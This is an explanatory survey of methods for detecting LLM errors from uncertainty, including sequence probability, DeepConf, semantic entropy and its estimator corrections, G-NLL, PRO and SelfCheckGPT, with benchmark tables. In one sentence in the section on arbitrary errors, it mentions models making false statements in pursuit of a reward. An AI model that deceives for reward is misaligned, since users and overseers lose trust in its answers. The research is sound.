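In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured how sequence probability relates to correctness in base and post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. Their six benchmarks cover competition mathematics (MATH500), science, academic subjects, medicine, programming and instruction following (IFEval). Most prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the probability usually covers the whole written solution. They also compared eight decoding methods, which choose tokens using the model's probabilities.

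When answers to different questions in the same dataset were compared, those with higher sequence probability were usually more likely to be correct. This relation was strongest on MATH500, was stronger where accuracy was higher, and hardly depended on the decoding method. It was positive in almost every case for post-trained models. Base models varied more, and on IFEval their more probable answers tended to be wrong. Zenn and Geiping suggest that this may be because the base models had seen too few examples of following instructions.

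Zenn and Geiping were surprised that post-trained models did better, since base models have a reputation for good calibration. But calibration and ranking are different properties, so post-trained models can rank answers better even if base models are better calibrated. For their main results, Zenn and Geiping averaged answers within ten groups before calculating the correlation. This removes most of the noise, so a correlation near 1 does not mean near-perfect error detection. Correlations over individual answers showed the same pattern but were weaker.

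The result changes when comparing several answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 answers per question and checked whether the more probable ones were right more often. The correlations between probability and correctness were spread evenly around zero for both base and post-trained models, and averaged above zero only on MATH500. They were more positive on questions the model usually got right. Majority voting among the samples also tended to beat voting weighted by probability.

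Sequence probability helps when comparing answers to different questions, probably because it partly measures how hard a question is. Hard questions tend to produce less probable answers and more errors. Answers to the same question share its difficulty, so differences in their probability may come largely from wording and length. Error detection mostly compares answers to different questions, so it can use sequence probability even when it is hard to pick the best of several answers to one question. The measure G-NLL, for example, scores only the answer built from the most probable token at each step.

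Making answers more probable does not reliably make them more accurate. Changing a decoding method's settings usually raised sequence probability, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method consistently beat ordinary low-temperature sampling. Length normalization made little difference to the rankings within a dataset. These results come from answers of at most 3,072 tokens, with Qwen3's thinking mode switched off. With thinking on, the models often reached the token limit before answering.

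### What written reasoning does to the final answer

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer leaves out the uncertainty over which reasoning it will write. Suppose a model has to read a length from a picture, and its reasoning concludes 3 inches in 60% of attempts and 2 inches in the other 40%. Each attempt then repeats its own conclusion, so the final answer may have a probability of 0.99 in both cases.

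In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied this effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The table shows how well two scores ranked the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, when prompted to reason, and in a version trained to reason. It uses the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Both scores apply only to the final answer.

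| Task | Score | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | Sequence probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Pet breeds | P(True), yes or no | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |
| General knowledge | Sequence probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| General knowledge | P(True), yes or no | 0.465 | 0.441 | 0.190 |
| Expert exam questions | Sequence probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
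| Expert exam questions | P(True), yes or no | 0.380 | 0.409 | 0.112 |
| Visual mathematics | Sequence probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Visual mathematics | P(True), yes or no | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |

Sequence probability got worse on every task. The version trained to reason answered 80.3% of visual mathematics questions correctly, compared with 63.6% without reasoning, but its answer probabilities ranked errors barely better than chance. P(True) held up better with prompted reasoning on most tasks, but in the version trained to reason it was worse on all four tasks than without reasoning. Agreement among ten sampled answers was more robust, and its ratio on visual mathematics rose from 0.345 to 0.684 with prompted reasoning.

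To test the cause, Welch and colleagues took general-knowledge questions where the reasoning had mentioned the final answer. They blanked out each mention and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 achieved without reasoning. Blanking out an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length does not explain the inflated confidence. The evidence is less clear for mathematics, where removing random tokens also damaged the ranking.

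Text-only models can repeat their own conclusions in the same way, although the size of the effect may differ. Nakkiran and colleagues also measured confidence across samples and found that base models were underconfident on school mathematics when they reasoned before answering. The models' most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the alternatives. A model usually cannot predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it, so the mechanism that keeps short answers calibrated does not apply.

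### Reading uncertainty from the reasoning

Even when the final answer shows no sign of uncertainty, the reasoning before it may. DeepConf scores a solution by its least confident stretch. It measures how strongly the probability at each token is concentrated on one candidate, averages this over windows of 2,048 tokens, and keeps the lowest average. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested the method on 500 mathematics problems, using 16 solutions per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

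DeepConf's AUROC for separating right and wrong solutions to the same problem was 0.585 on MATH500 and 0.625 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Preferring shorter solutions did better on MATH500, at 0.715, and about equally well on GSM8K, at 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of DeepConf's score that length explained, its AUROC was 0.486 on MATH500 and 0.520 on GSM8K, about the same as guessing.

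The measure is linked to length because it takes a minimum, and a longer solution has more chances to contain a stretch of low confidence. Averaging would smooth out rapid, random changes in confidence, but slower drifts remain. Wrong solutions also had slightly more rapid fluctuations in confidence. This signal did not depend entirely on length, but it was too weak to improve a majority vote.

The test covers one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong solutions to compare. It compares answers to the same question, and Zenn and Geiping also found little relation between probability and correctness in such comparisons. A low-confidence stretch might still help separate hard problems from easy ones.

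Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, began with a method that multiplies the probabilities of the reasoning tokens that matter to the answer. Replacing those probabilities with one constant generally improved calibration, which suggested that the number of selected tokens was more useful than their probabilities. They compared two models' token probabilities instead.

One proposed method runs two models over the same reasoning and measures how much their next-token probabilities differ, using the formula for the mutual information of a two-member ensemble. It then counts the tokens where the difference exceeds a threshold. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each such token, to a minimum of 0.05. Across eight models and four mathematics benchmarks, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 13.0%, compared with 39.3% for the length-normalized probability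 of the whole solution.

Accuracy fell almost steadily as the count rose, so the count may help with ranking as well as calibration. But longer reasoning gives the two models more tokens to disagree on. Given Mallappa's results, length alone is an important baseline for this method too.

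## How does semantic entropy work?

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when the model answers the same question several times. The score is low if the answers mean the same thing, even if they are all worded differently. This avoids the problem that paraphrases cause for sequence probability. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) extended it to chat models and longer texts.

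### From sampled answers to a score

1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. A second model compares each new answer with the first answer in every existing group. It judges whether each entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true as well.
3. If entailment holds in both directions, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
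4. Each group gets a probability.
5. The score is the entropy of these probabilities.

The second model sees the question along with the answers. On its own, "Paris" entails nothing, but as a reply to a question about the capital of France it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa that labels pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for single-sentence answers. The method compares each answer with only one member of a group, so ten answers that all agree need nine comparisons instead of the 45 needed to check every pair.

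For a question x whose answers fall into groups C₁ to C_K, the version weighted by sequence probabilities is:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} P_i \ln P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}$$

Farquhar and colleagues normalize each sequence probability for length. The division makes the groups' probabilities add up to 1, since length-normalized probabilities can add up to more than that. The count-only version, also called discrete semantic entropy, needs nothing but the text of the answers. If n_i of the N answers are in group i, then:

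$$P_i = \frac{n_i}{N}$$

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers. If we treat them as ten separate strings, each has a probability of 0.1, and their entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If we group them by meaning and get groups of six, three and one, the semantic entropy, estimated from counts alone, is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90 nats. If all ten meant the same thing, it would be zero.

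The weighted version can give a different result. Suppose the length-normalized probability is 0.5 for each answer in the largest group, 0.4 for each in the second and 0.1 for the lone answer. The groups' totals are then 3.0, 1.2 and 0.1, or 70%, 28% and 2% of the sum, and the entropy falls to 0.69. Weighting therefore reduces the influence of a sampled answer that is improbable. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, the two versions detected errors about equally well.

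Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so it doesn't distinguish between good and bad answers to the same question. In the example, the score is 0.90 whether the user sees the majority's answer or the one that differs. Farquhar and colleagues generated a separate answer at a low temperature to estimate the model's best answer, and tested whether the entropy predicted that answer's correctness.

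### How well it detected errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models, at sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from CoQA, where the model answers from a given passage, and TriviaQA, where it answers from memory. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.80 for length-normalized entropy over the exact wordings, and 0.77 compared with 0.75 on CoQA. These gains are modest, perhaps because most answers were short and left little room for paraphrase.

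On TriviaQA, the model's ten answers to a question had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when it got the question wrong and 1.9 when it got it right. Counting the meanings alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, so the count provides much of semantic entropy's signal.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, Wikipedia, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. The models answered in full sentences and without supporting passages, which would have made the questions too easy. The researchers computed semantic entropy from ten sampled answers to each question. The table averages the results over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

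| Method | What the score reflects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's judgement of its own answer, after seeing the other samples and some solved examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of answers over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state | 0.687 |

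The advantage over naive entropy was about four times as large as it had been on TriviaQA in 2023. Full sentences offer more ways to say the same thing, which probably explains much of the difference. Semantic entropy was also consistent, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

Semantic entropy's lead over P(True) may not last. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) later compared the two methods on four of the same datasets. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, P(True) averaged 0.45, worse than guessing, while count-only semantic entropy with five samples averaged 0.77. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 2025, the averages were 0.73 and 0.76.

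### Extending it to paragraphs

Two biographies that agree on nine facts and differ on the tenth do not entail each other, so the basic method would put them in separate groups. Resampling one sentence at a time does not solve this, because the new sentence may be about the person's family when the original was about their job. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions:

1. An LLM splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
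2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The count-only semantic entropy of those three answers and the original claim gives a score for each question.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

They tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of which were false. Semantic entropy had a clearly higher AUROC than an adapted P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. When up to about 20% of the claims were rejected, semantic entropy also gave the best accuracy on the remaining claims. Beyond that, P(True) was slightly better.

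The test covers only 21 biographies, and the method takes a lot of compute. It generates 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in total, in addition to the calls that write the questions. Most of its mistakes came from questions that didn't address the claim's main point.

### A method for arbitrary errors

The 2024 paper claims to detect only what it calls confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, the model sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the Oxford group behind the method, explains that people now use "hallucination" for almost any kind of error, and that there is no reason to expect all these errors to share one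 mechanism.

The claim excludes misconceptions learned from training data, systematic reasoning failures, and false statements that a model makes in pursuit of a reward. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, Farquhar warned that the method won't catch consistent mistakes. For example, the semantic entropy is zero if all ten answers give the same wrong date.

The tests nevertheless counted every wrong answer as an error, whatever its cause. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also suggest that confabulations are a major share of all errors, because semantic entropy beat embedding regression, which can learn to recognise other kinds of error too. This evidence is indirect, since the regression may have done worse only for lack of training data (it had 400 examples per dataset). The 0.790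 figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to catch wrong answers of any kind.

### Where the procedure breaks

Everything after sampling depends on the entailment model. Kuhn and colleagues checked its decisions by hand and found it was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. The method can fail even when the entailment model is right, because it treats two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the method put the answers into separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

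For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This would merge the year with the full date, but it can make the groups depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates match it and the entropy is zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins it but "3 March 1998" contradicts it, and the entropy is 0.64. The strict rule can also depend on order when the entailment model makes mistakes, although Kuhn and colleagues did not find this a noticeable problem in practice.

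Kernel language entropy uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into all-or-nothing groups. As *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the method links each pair of answers with a weight equal to the number of directions in which entailment holds. "1998" and "1 October 1998" would get a weight of 1, halfway between unrelated answers (0) and equivalent ones (2). The method turns these weights into a similarity matrix and computes an entropy from the matrix's eigenvalues.

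Temperature matters because the samples have to vary without becoming nonsense. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5. At 1.5, many of OPT's answers on CoQA were meaningless combinations of words from the passage, the entailment model's accuracy fell to 61%, and semantic entropy did worse than length-normalized entropy. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 but excluded the least likely tokens at each step, and they did not find the method very sensitive to these choices. Newer models and this filtering may both have helped.

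Semantic entropy can also be high when a question has several right answers. A model asked to name a city in France might give ten different cities, all correct, which would produce a semantic entropy of 2.30. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe such scores as indicators of semantic diversity, which need not mean error. A threshold chosen on questions with one right answer would reject many good answers to open-ended questions.

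### Why few samples underestimate entropy

A meaning that does not appear among the samples counts as having zero probability. If a model's answers to a question have ten equally likely meanings, the true entropy is 2.30, but ten samples will include only about 6.5 of those meanings on average, and the count-only estimate will average 1.77. With twenty equally likely meanings, the true entropy is 3.00, but ten samples cannot give an estimate above 2.30.

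Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the diversity of species from a small catch. A standard solution, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of species seen exactly once. If f₁ of the n samples are the only ones with their meaning, the total probability of the unseen meanings is about f₁/n. The share already covered is then C = 1 − f₁/n. The Chao–Shen estimator uses it to correct the entropy:

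$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{C P_i \ln (C P_i)}{1-(1-C P_i)^n}$$

Multiplying by C lowers the probabilities of the meanings already seen, to leave room for those not yet seen. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that lowered probability appears at least once in n samples. Dividing by it gives extra weight to rare meanings, to make up for similarly rare ones that the samples missed. For groups of six, three and one, f₁ is 1 and C is 0.9, and the estimate rises from 0.90 to 1.06.

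The Good–Turing estimate works poorly at the extremes. If every answer has a different meaning, C is zero and the formula fails. If no meaning appears exactly once, the formula makes no correction. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with an estimate of the number of meanings based on entailment strengths. They tested five chat models with up to 12 billion parameters on four datasets, comparing estimates from ten samples with a weighted semantic entropy from 100.

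Their estimator had a lower mean squared error than the count-only version in all 20 combinations. The gains were largest on biomedical questions, which can have up to 15 reference answers. For Gemma 3, the error on these questions fell from 1.79 to 0.69, compared with a drop from 0.09 to 0.06 on single-answer questions from the HotpotQA dataset. The version weighted by sequence probabilities underestimates semantic entropy in the same way as the count-only version.

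*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) estimates the missing probability differently. It starts with a guess, m, and scales down the observed frequencies so they sum to 1 − m. It divides m equally among an estimated number of unseen meanings, then calculates how much probability ten samples would miss on average under that distribution. The final estimate is the value of m for which the calculated result equals m. For groups of six, three and one, and assuming one unseen meaning, this is about 0.08, close to the Good–Turing estimate of 0.10.

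In simulations with ten samples and 20 to 50 equally likely categories, SENECA cut the typical error in the entropy estimate from 1.39 to 0.49. It helped much less with detecting wrong LLM answers. Across five models and six datasets, SENECA and several older corrections had a higher average AUROC than both standard versions of semantic entropy, but they differed from one another by less than 0.001. An estimate of the number of meanings performed best. A correction that raises most scores by similar amounts barely changes their order, so it has little effect on AUROC. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose another correction in *Mind the Unseen Mass*. It relies more on rarely seen meanings when the samples seem to have missed a lot.

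Ciosek and colleagues' Bayesian estimator showed a clearer benefit with very few samples. It considers many possible distributions over meanings, gives more weight to those that fit the samples, and averages their entropies. It also uses sequence probabilities to rule out some distributions. For example, if the model gives the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the meaning of that answer must have a probability of at least 0.6. The estimator can therefore be used even with a single sample, because an answer with a probability near 1 leaves little room for other meanings.

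The estimator's AUROC, averaged over three models and four datasets, was 0.749 with two samples and 0.781 with five, compared with 0.677 and 0.765 for the count-only version. The estimator can also stop early on questions where the entropy is already clear and use more samples on the rest, which let it match the AUROC of the earlier versions with 59% as many samples. However, it needs sequence probabilities, as well as 200 prompts from each dataset to estimate the expected number of meanings.

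### Aleatoric or epistemic?

Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) equates it with aleatoric semantic uncertainty, and McCabe and Huang also call it aleatoric. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that semantic entropy fails to capture epistemic uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues don't distinguish between the two kinds in their analysis, but they attribute the errors it detects to a lack of knowledge, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. Ciosek and colleagues treat it as a combination of the two.

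Much of the debate over whether semantic entropy measures epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty comes from using two definitions. The formula for ensembles counts only disagreement between members as epistemic. Semantic entropy uses a single model, so by this definition it is aleatoric. But the usual definition is based on the cause of the uncertainty. If a single model gives ten different birth years for an obscure poet, the uncertainty is epistemic because the question has one right answer and the model hasn't learned it. If the model is asked to name a French city and gives ten different ones, the entropy is the same, but the uncertainty is aleatoric because the question has many right answers.

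The aleatoric and epistemic labels can even swap. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps one model and varies the interpretation of the question. Disagreement between interpretations is then aleatoric because it comes from an ambiguous question, and the entropy that remains within each interpretation is epistemic.

Semantic entropy reflects both gaps in the model's knowledge and questions that are unclear or have several right answers. It therefore works best as an error detector on clear questions with a single right answer, where variation in meaning is more likely to come from missing knowledge.

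## Does sampling several answers beat the probability of one?

Semantic entropy requires about ten extra answers per question and a second model to compare their meanings. The probability of a single answer takes almost no extra computation where the provider returns log-probabilities, because the model computes it while writing. For short factual answers, this probability detects errors about as well as ten samples do. Sampling has the clearest advantage when the model writes out its reasoning first, and it also does much better on some small models. In other settings, the published results conflict, partly because of how researchers grade the answers.

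### How G-NLL scores one answer

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) argues that a single answer is enough to estimate uncertainty. Its measure, G-NLL, is the negative log-likelihood of the answer a model gives under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

They derive it from scoring rules. A scoring rule compares a probability distribution with an outcome and returns a penalty. To measure uncertainty about a question x, they treat the model's own possible answers as the outcomes and take the average penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for an answer y is −ln p(y | x), and the average is the entropy. Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 for the model's most probable answer, y*, and 1 for any other:

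$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\log}] = -\sum_{y} p(y\mid x)\ln p(y\mid x), \qquad \mathbb{E}[S_{0\text{-}1}] = 1 - p(y^{*}\mid x)$$

The full derivation also averages over other models that the same training data could have produced, which adds a term for epistemic uncertainty. That term is impractical to estimate for an LLM, so Aichberger and colleagues drop it. They also replace 1 − p(y* | x) with −ln p(y* | x), which ranks the questions in the same order and is easier to compute for very small probabilities.

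Finding y* exactly would mean searching every possible answer. Greedy decoding approximates it by maximizing each token separately:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\Bigl(\max_{v}\, p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

If the three tokens of a greedy answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer has a probability of 0.684 and a G-NLL of 0.38. A higher G-NLL means more uncertainty.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 0.6 or B with 0.4, and the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces an answer with a probability of 0.30, although the best answer starting with B has a probability of 0.36. Beam search, which tracks several partial answers at once, would find it. On TriviaQA, though, beam search made the measure only slightly better at detecting errors.

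### Why one answer might be enough

The zero-one rule fits error detection well. Suppose a model gives its best answer a probability of 0.6 on two questions. On the first, two alternatives have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and on the second, forty alternatives have 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.90 for the first question and 2.15 for the second, but G-NLL is 0.51 for both. If the model's probabilities are accurate, its best answer has a 60% chance of being right on both questions.

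This reasoning works only if each answer has one main wording, because paraphrases split an answer's probability between them. Aichberger and colleagues note that the zero-one rule could use the most probable meaning instead, but estimating that would again require several samples.

Their other argument concerns sampling noise. Suppose someone draws answers from the model and wants one whose log-probability is within ε of the best. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw N₁ answers, where P_ε is the total probability of all answers that close to the best. Estimating the entropy to within ε is guaranteed with N₂ answers, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible log-probabilities:

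$$N_1 = \frac{1}{P_\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}, \qquad N_2 = \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

N₁ is 6 and N₂ is about 3,000 when ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05, half the probability lies near the best answer, and log-probabilities span 20 nats. These are worst-case guarantees, and ten samples usually estimate entropy far better than N₂ suggests. An error detector also only needs to rank answers in the right order. More accurate entropy estimates such as SENECA barely improved AUROC, so noise in the estimate is a weaker objection to sampling than the formulas imply.

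### G-NLL against semantic entropy

Aichberger and colleagues tested base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon Mamba (7 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems). The models answered each question both in a short phrase and in a full sentence. The sampling methods used ten answers, drawn at whichever of three temperatures worked best on held-out questions. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three datasets when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded the answers. Semantic entropy here is the count-only version, which had the best overall average of the sampling methods.

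| Model | Short phrase: G-NLL | Short phrase: semantic entropy | Full sentence: G-NLL | Full sentence: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.726 | 0.719 | 0.649 | 0.600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.722 | 0.694 | 0.615 | 0.609 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.649 | 0.571 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.562 | 0.600 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B, base | 0.728 | 0.716 | 0.612 | 0.624 |
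| Falcon Mamba 7B, chat | 0.719 | 0.711 | 0.615 | 0.629 |

The short answers were also graded by word overlap with the reference answer, which brings the total to 18 comparisons. G-NLL averaged 0.721 and count-only semantic entropy 0.707. G-NLL beat all five sampling methods in 13 of the 18, but its lead over the best of them was statistically significant in only five. When the models answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest measured uncertainty, accuracy was 72.9% with G-NLL as the measure and 71.8% with semantic entropy.

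G-NLL did less well on chat models, the kind most people use. It led on full sentences from two of the three base models, but on full sentences from chat models it averaged 0.597, against 0.613 for semantic entropy. For the 70-billion-parameter chat model, some form of semantic entropy was ahead in all three comparisons, though only slightly on short answers. Most of G-NLL's overall lead came from TriviaQA, where it scored 0.725 against 0.692, averaged over models, answer lengths and graders. The same averages were 0.768 against 0.759 on SVAMP and 0.669 against 0.671 on Natural Questions.

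Neither method worked well on full sentences. In 2024, semantic entropy's developers reported an average of 0.790 for sentence-length answers on datasets that included these three. The models and graders were different, but such a large gap is hard to explain and makes small differences between methods less persuasive.

Dividing G-NLL by the number of tokens made it worse, especially on full sentences, where its average fell from 0.617 to 0.547. Aichberger and colleagues explain that averaging dilutes the few improbable tokens that signal a likely error. Length itself may also help the unnormalized score, because longer answers are wrong more often or because graders mark them wrong more often.

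### Adding the runner-up answers

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, object that the top answer alone says too little when several answers are plausible. Their method, PRO (short for "probability only"), generates ten answers, keeps the K most probable, and ignores their meanings. With probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_K, the score is:

$$\mathrm{PRO}(x) = -\ln p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

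This is the lowest value the entropy could have, given the top K probabilities. Any answer outside the top K has a probability of at most p_K, so its negative log-probability is at least −ln p_K. Using that minimum for all the remaining answers gives the formula. For top probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, PRO is 1.36. With K = 1 it is 0.69, which is −ln 0.5, the quantity that G-NLL approximates.

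PRO keeps every answer whose probability exceeds a threshold, so K varies from question to question. Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold for each model and dataset using about 100 validation questions. They tested five models with 2 to 40 billion parameters. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Semantic density, a sampling method, measures how close in meaning the other answers are to the one given.

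| Dataset | Model | One answer's log-likelihood | PRO | Semantic entropy | Semantic density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma 2B | 0.806 | 0.819 | 0.668 | 0.799 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 7B | 0.812 | 0.841 | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 2 13B | 0.684 | 0.802 | 0.682 | 0.862 |
| TriviaQA | Falcon 11B | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.592 | 0.706 |
| TriviaQA | Falcon 40B | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.724 | 0.700 |
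| SciQ | Gemma 2B | 0.728 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 0.719 |
| SciQ | Gemma 7B | 0.755 | 0.787 | 0.622 | 0.741 |
| SciQ | Llama 2 13B | 0.600 | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.706 |
| SciQ | Falcon 11B | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.554 | 0.724 |
| SciQ | Falcon 40B | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.613 | 0.668 |

The runner-up answers helped most on Llama 2 13B, where they raised the score by about 0.12 on both datasets. In three rows, PRO's score equals the single-answer score, which suggests that the tuned threshold removed every answer but the first.

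These results are weaker evidence against sampling than they look. PRO itself generates ten answers, so it avoids only the step of comparing their meanings. Semantic density did better than PRO on two of the five models on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy's scores are unusually low, possibly in part because Nguyen and colleagues generated the answers with diverse beam search, which deliberately makes answers differ. The share of answers with each meaning then no longer reflects how often the model would give an answer with that meaning.

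### The case for sampling

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, measures whether further samples support the answer that the user sees. After giving that answer, the model answers the same question several more times. An evaluator rates how inconsistent each extra sample is with the first answer, and the score is the average rating. Unlike semantic entropy, this score depends on which answer the user sees. If six of ten extra samples agree with the answer, the score is 0.4. If the user had instead seen an answer that only one of those ten samples supports, the score would be 0.9.

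*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares SelfCheckGPT with sequence probability and other scores on five recent models. One of the other scores, Deg, measures how much the sampled answers disagree across all pairs. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA and on GSM8K's school word problems when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. Sequence probability is missing for DeepSeek-V3 because Ou and colleagues treated the interface they used as returning only text.

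| Benchmark | Model | Sequence probability | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.618 | 0.796 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.597 | 0.833 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.676 | 0.650 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B | 0.847 | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.757 |
| TriviaQA | DeepSeek-V3 | – | 0.479 | – | 0.573 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.588 | 0.540 | 0.617 |
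| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.583 | 0.660 | 0.604 | 0.671 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.473 | 0.438 | 0.459 | 0.457 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 4B | 0.610 | 0.545 | 0.511 | 0.518 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V3 | – | 0.678 | – | 0.685 |

On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT beat sequence probability by 0.18 on the smaller Llama model and 0.24 on the larger one. But sequence probability led by 0.11 on Qwen3 4B and by 0.03 on Qwen3 1.7B. Model size cannot explain this reversal, since the two families overlap in size. The GSM8K results are weaker evidence because the four small models got nearly every problem wrong without written reasoning, which left very few right answers to compare.

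On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT did slightly worse than guessing at detecting errors by DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model tested. One likely reason is that a strong model gives the same answer nearly every time, right or wrong, which leaves little disagreement to measure.

Sequence probability may have done so badly on the Llama models because they wrote long answers, so that the number of tokens affected the score far more than uncertainty about the fact did. On TriviaQA, its expected calibration error and Brier score were almost identical, at 0.29 for the 1B model and 0.52 for the 3B model. This happens when nearly every confidence value is close to zero, since both measures then equal the model's accuracy, and multiplying the probabilities of many tokens can produce values that small. Length normalization hardly helped, with AUROCs of 0.628 and 0.606. On Qwen3 4B, where sequence probability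 worked well, the two calibration figures differed from each other and from the accuracy.

Written reasoning made sampling much more useful. When Qwen3 1.7B reasoned before answering, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.650 to 0.820, while sequence probability's rose from 0.676 to 0.692. On GSM8K with reasoning, SelfCheckGPT reached 0.907 and sequence probability 0.708. Averaged over the models and tasks, reasoning improved the ranking measures by 16% for methods that compare samples and by 10% for single-pass methods. This agrees with Welch and colleagues' results for vision-language models.

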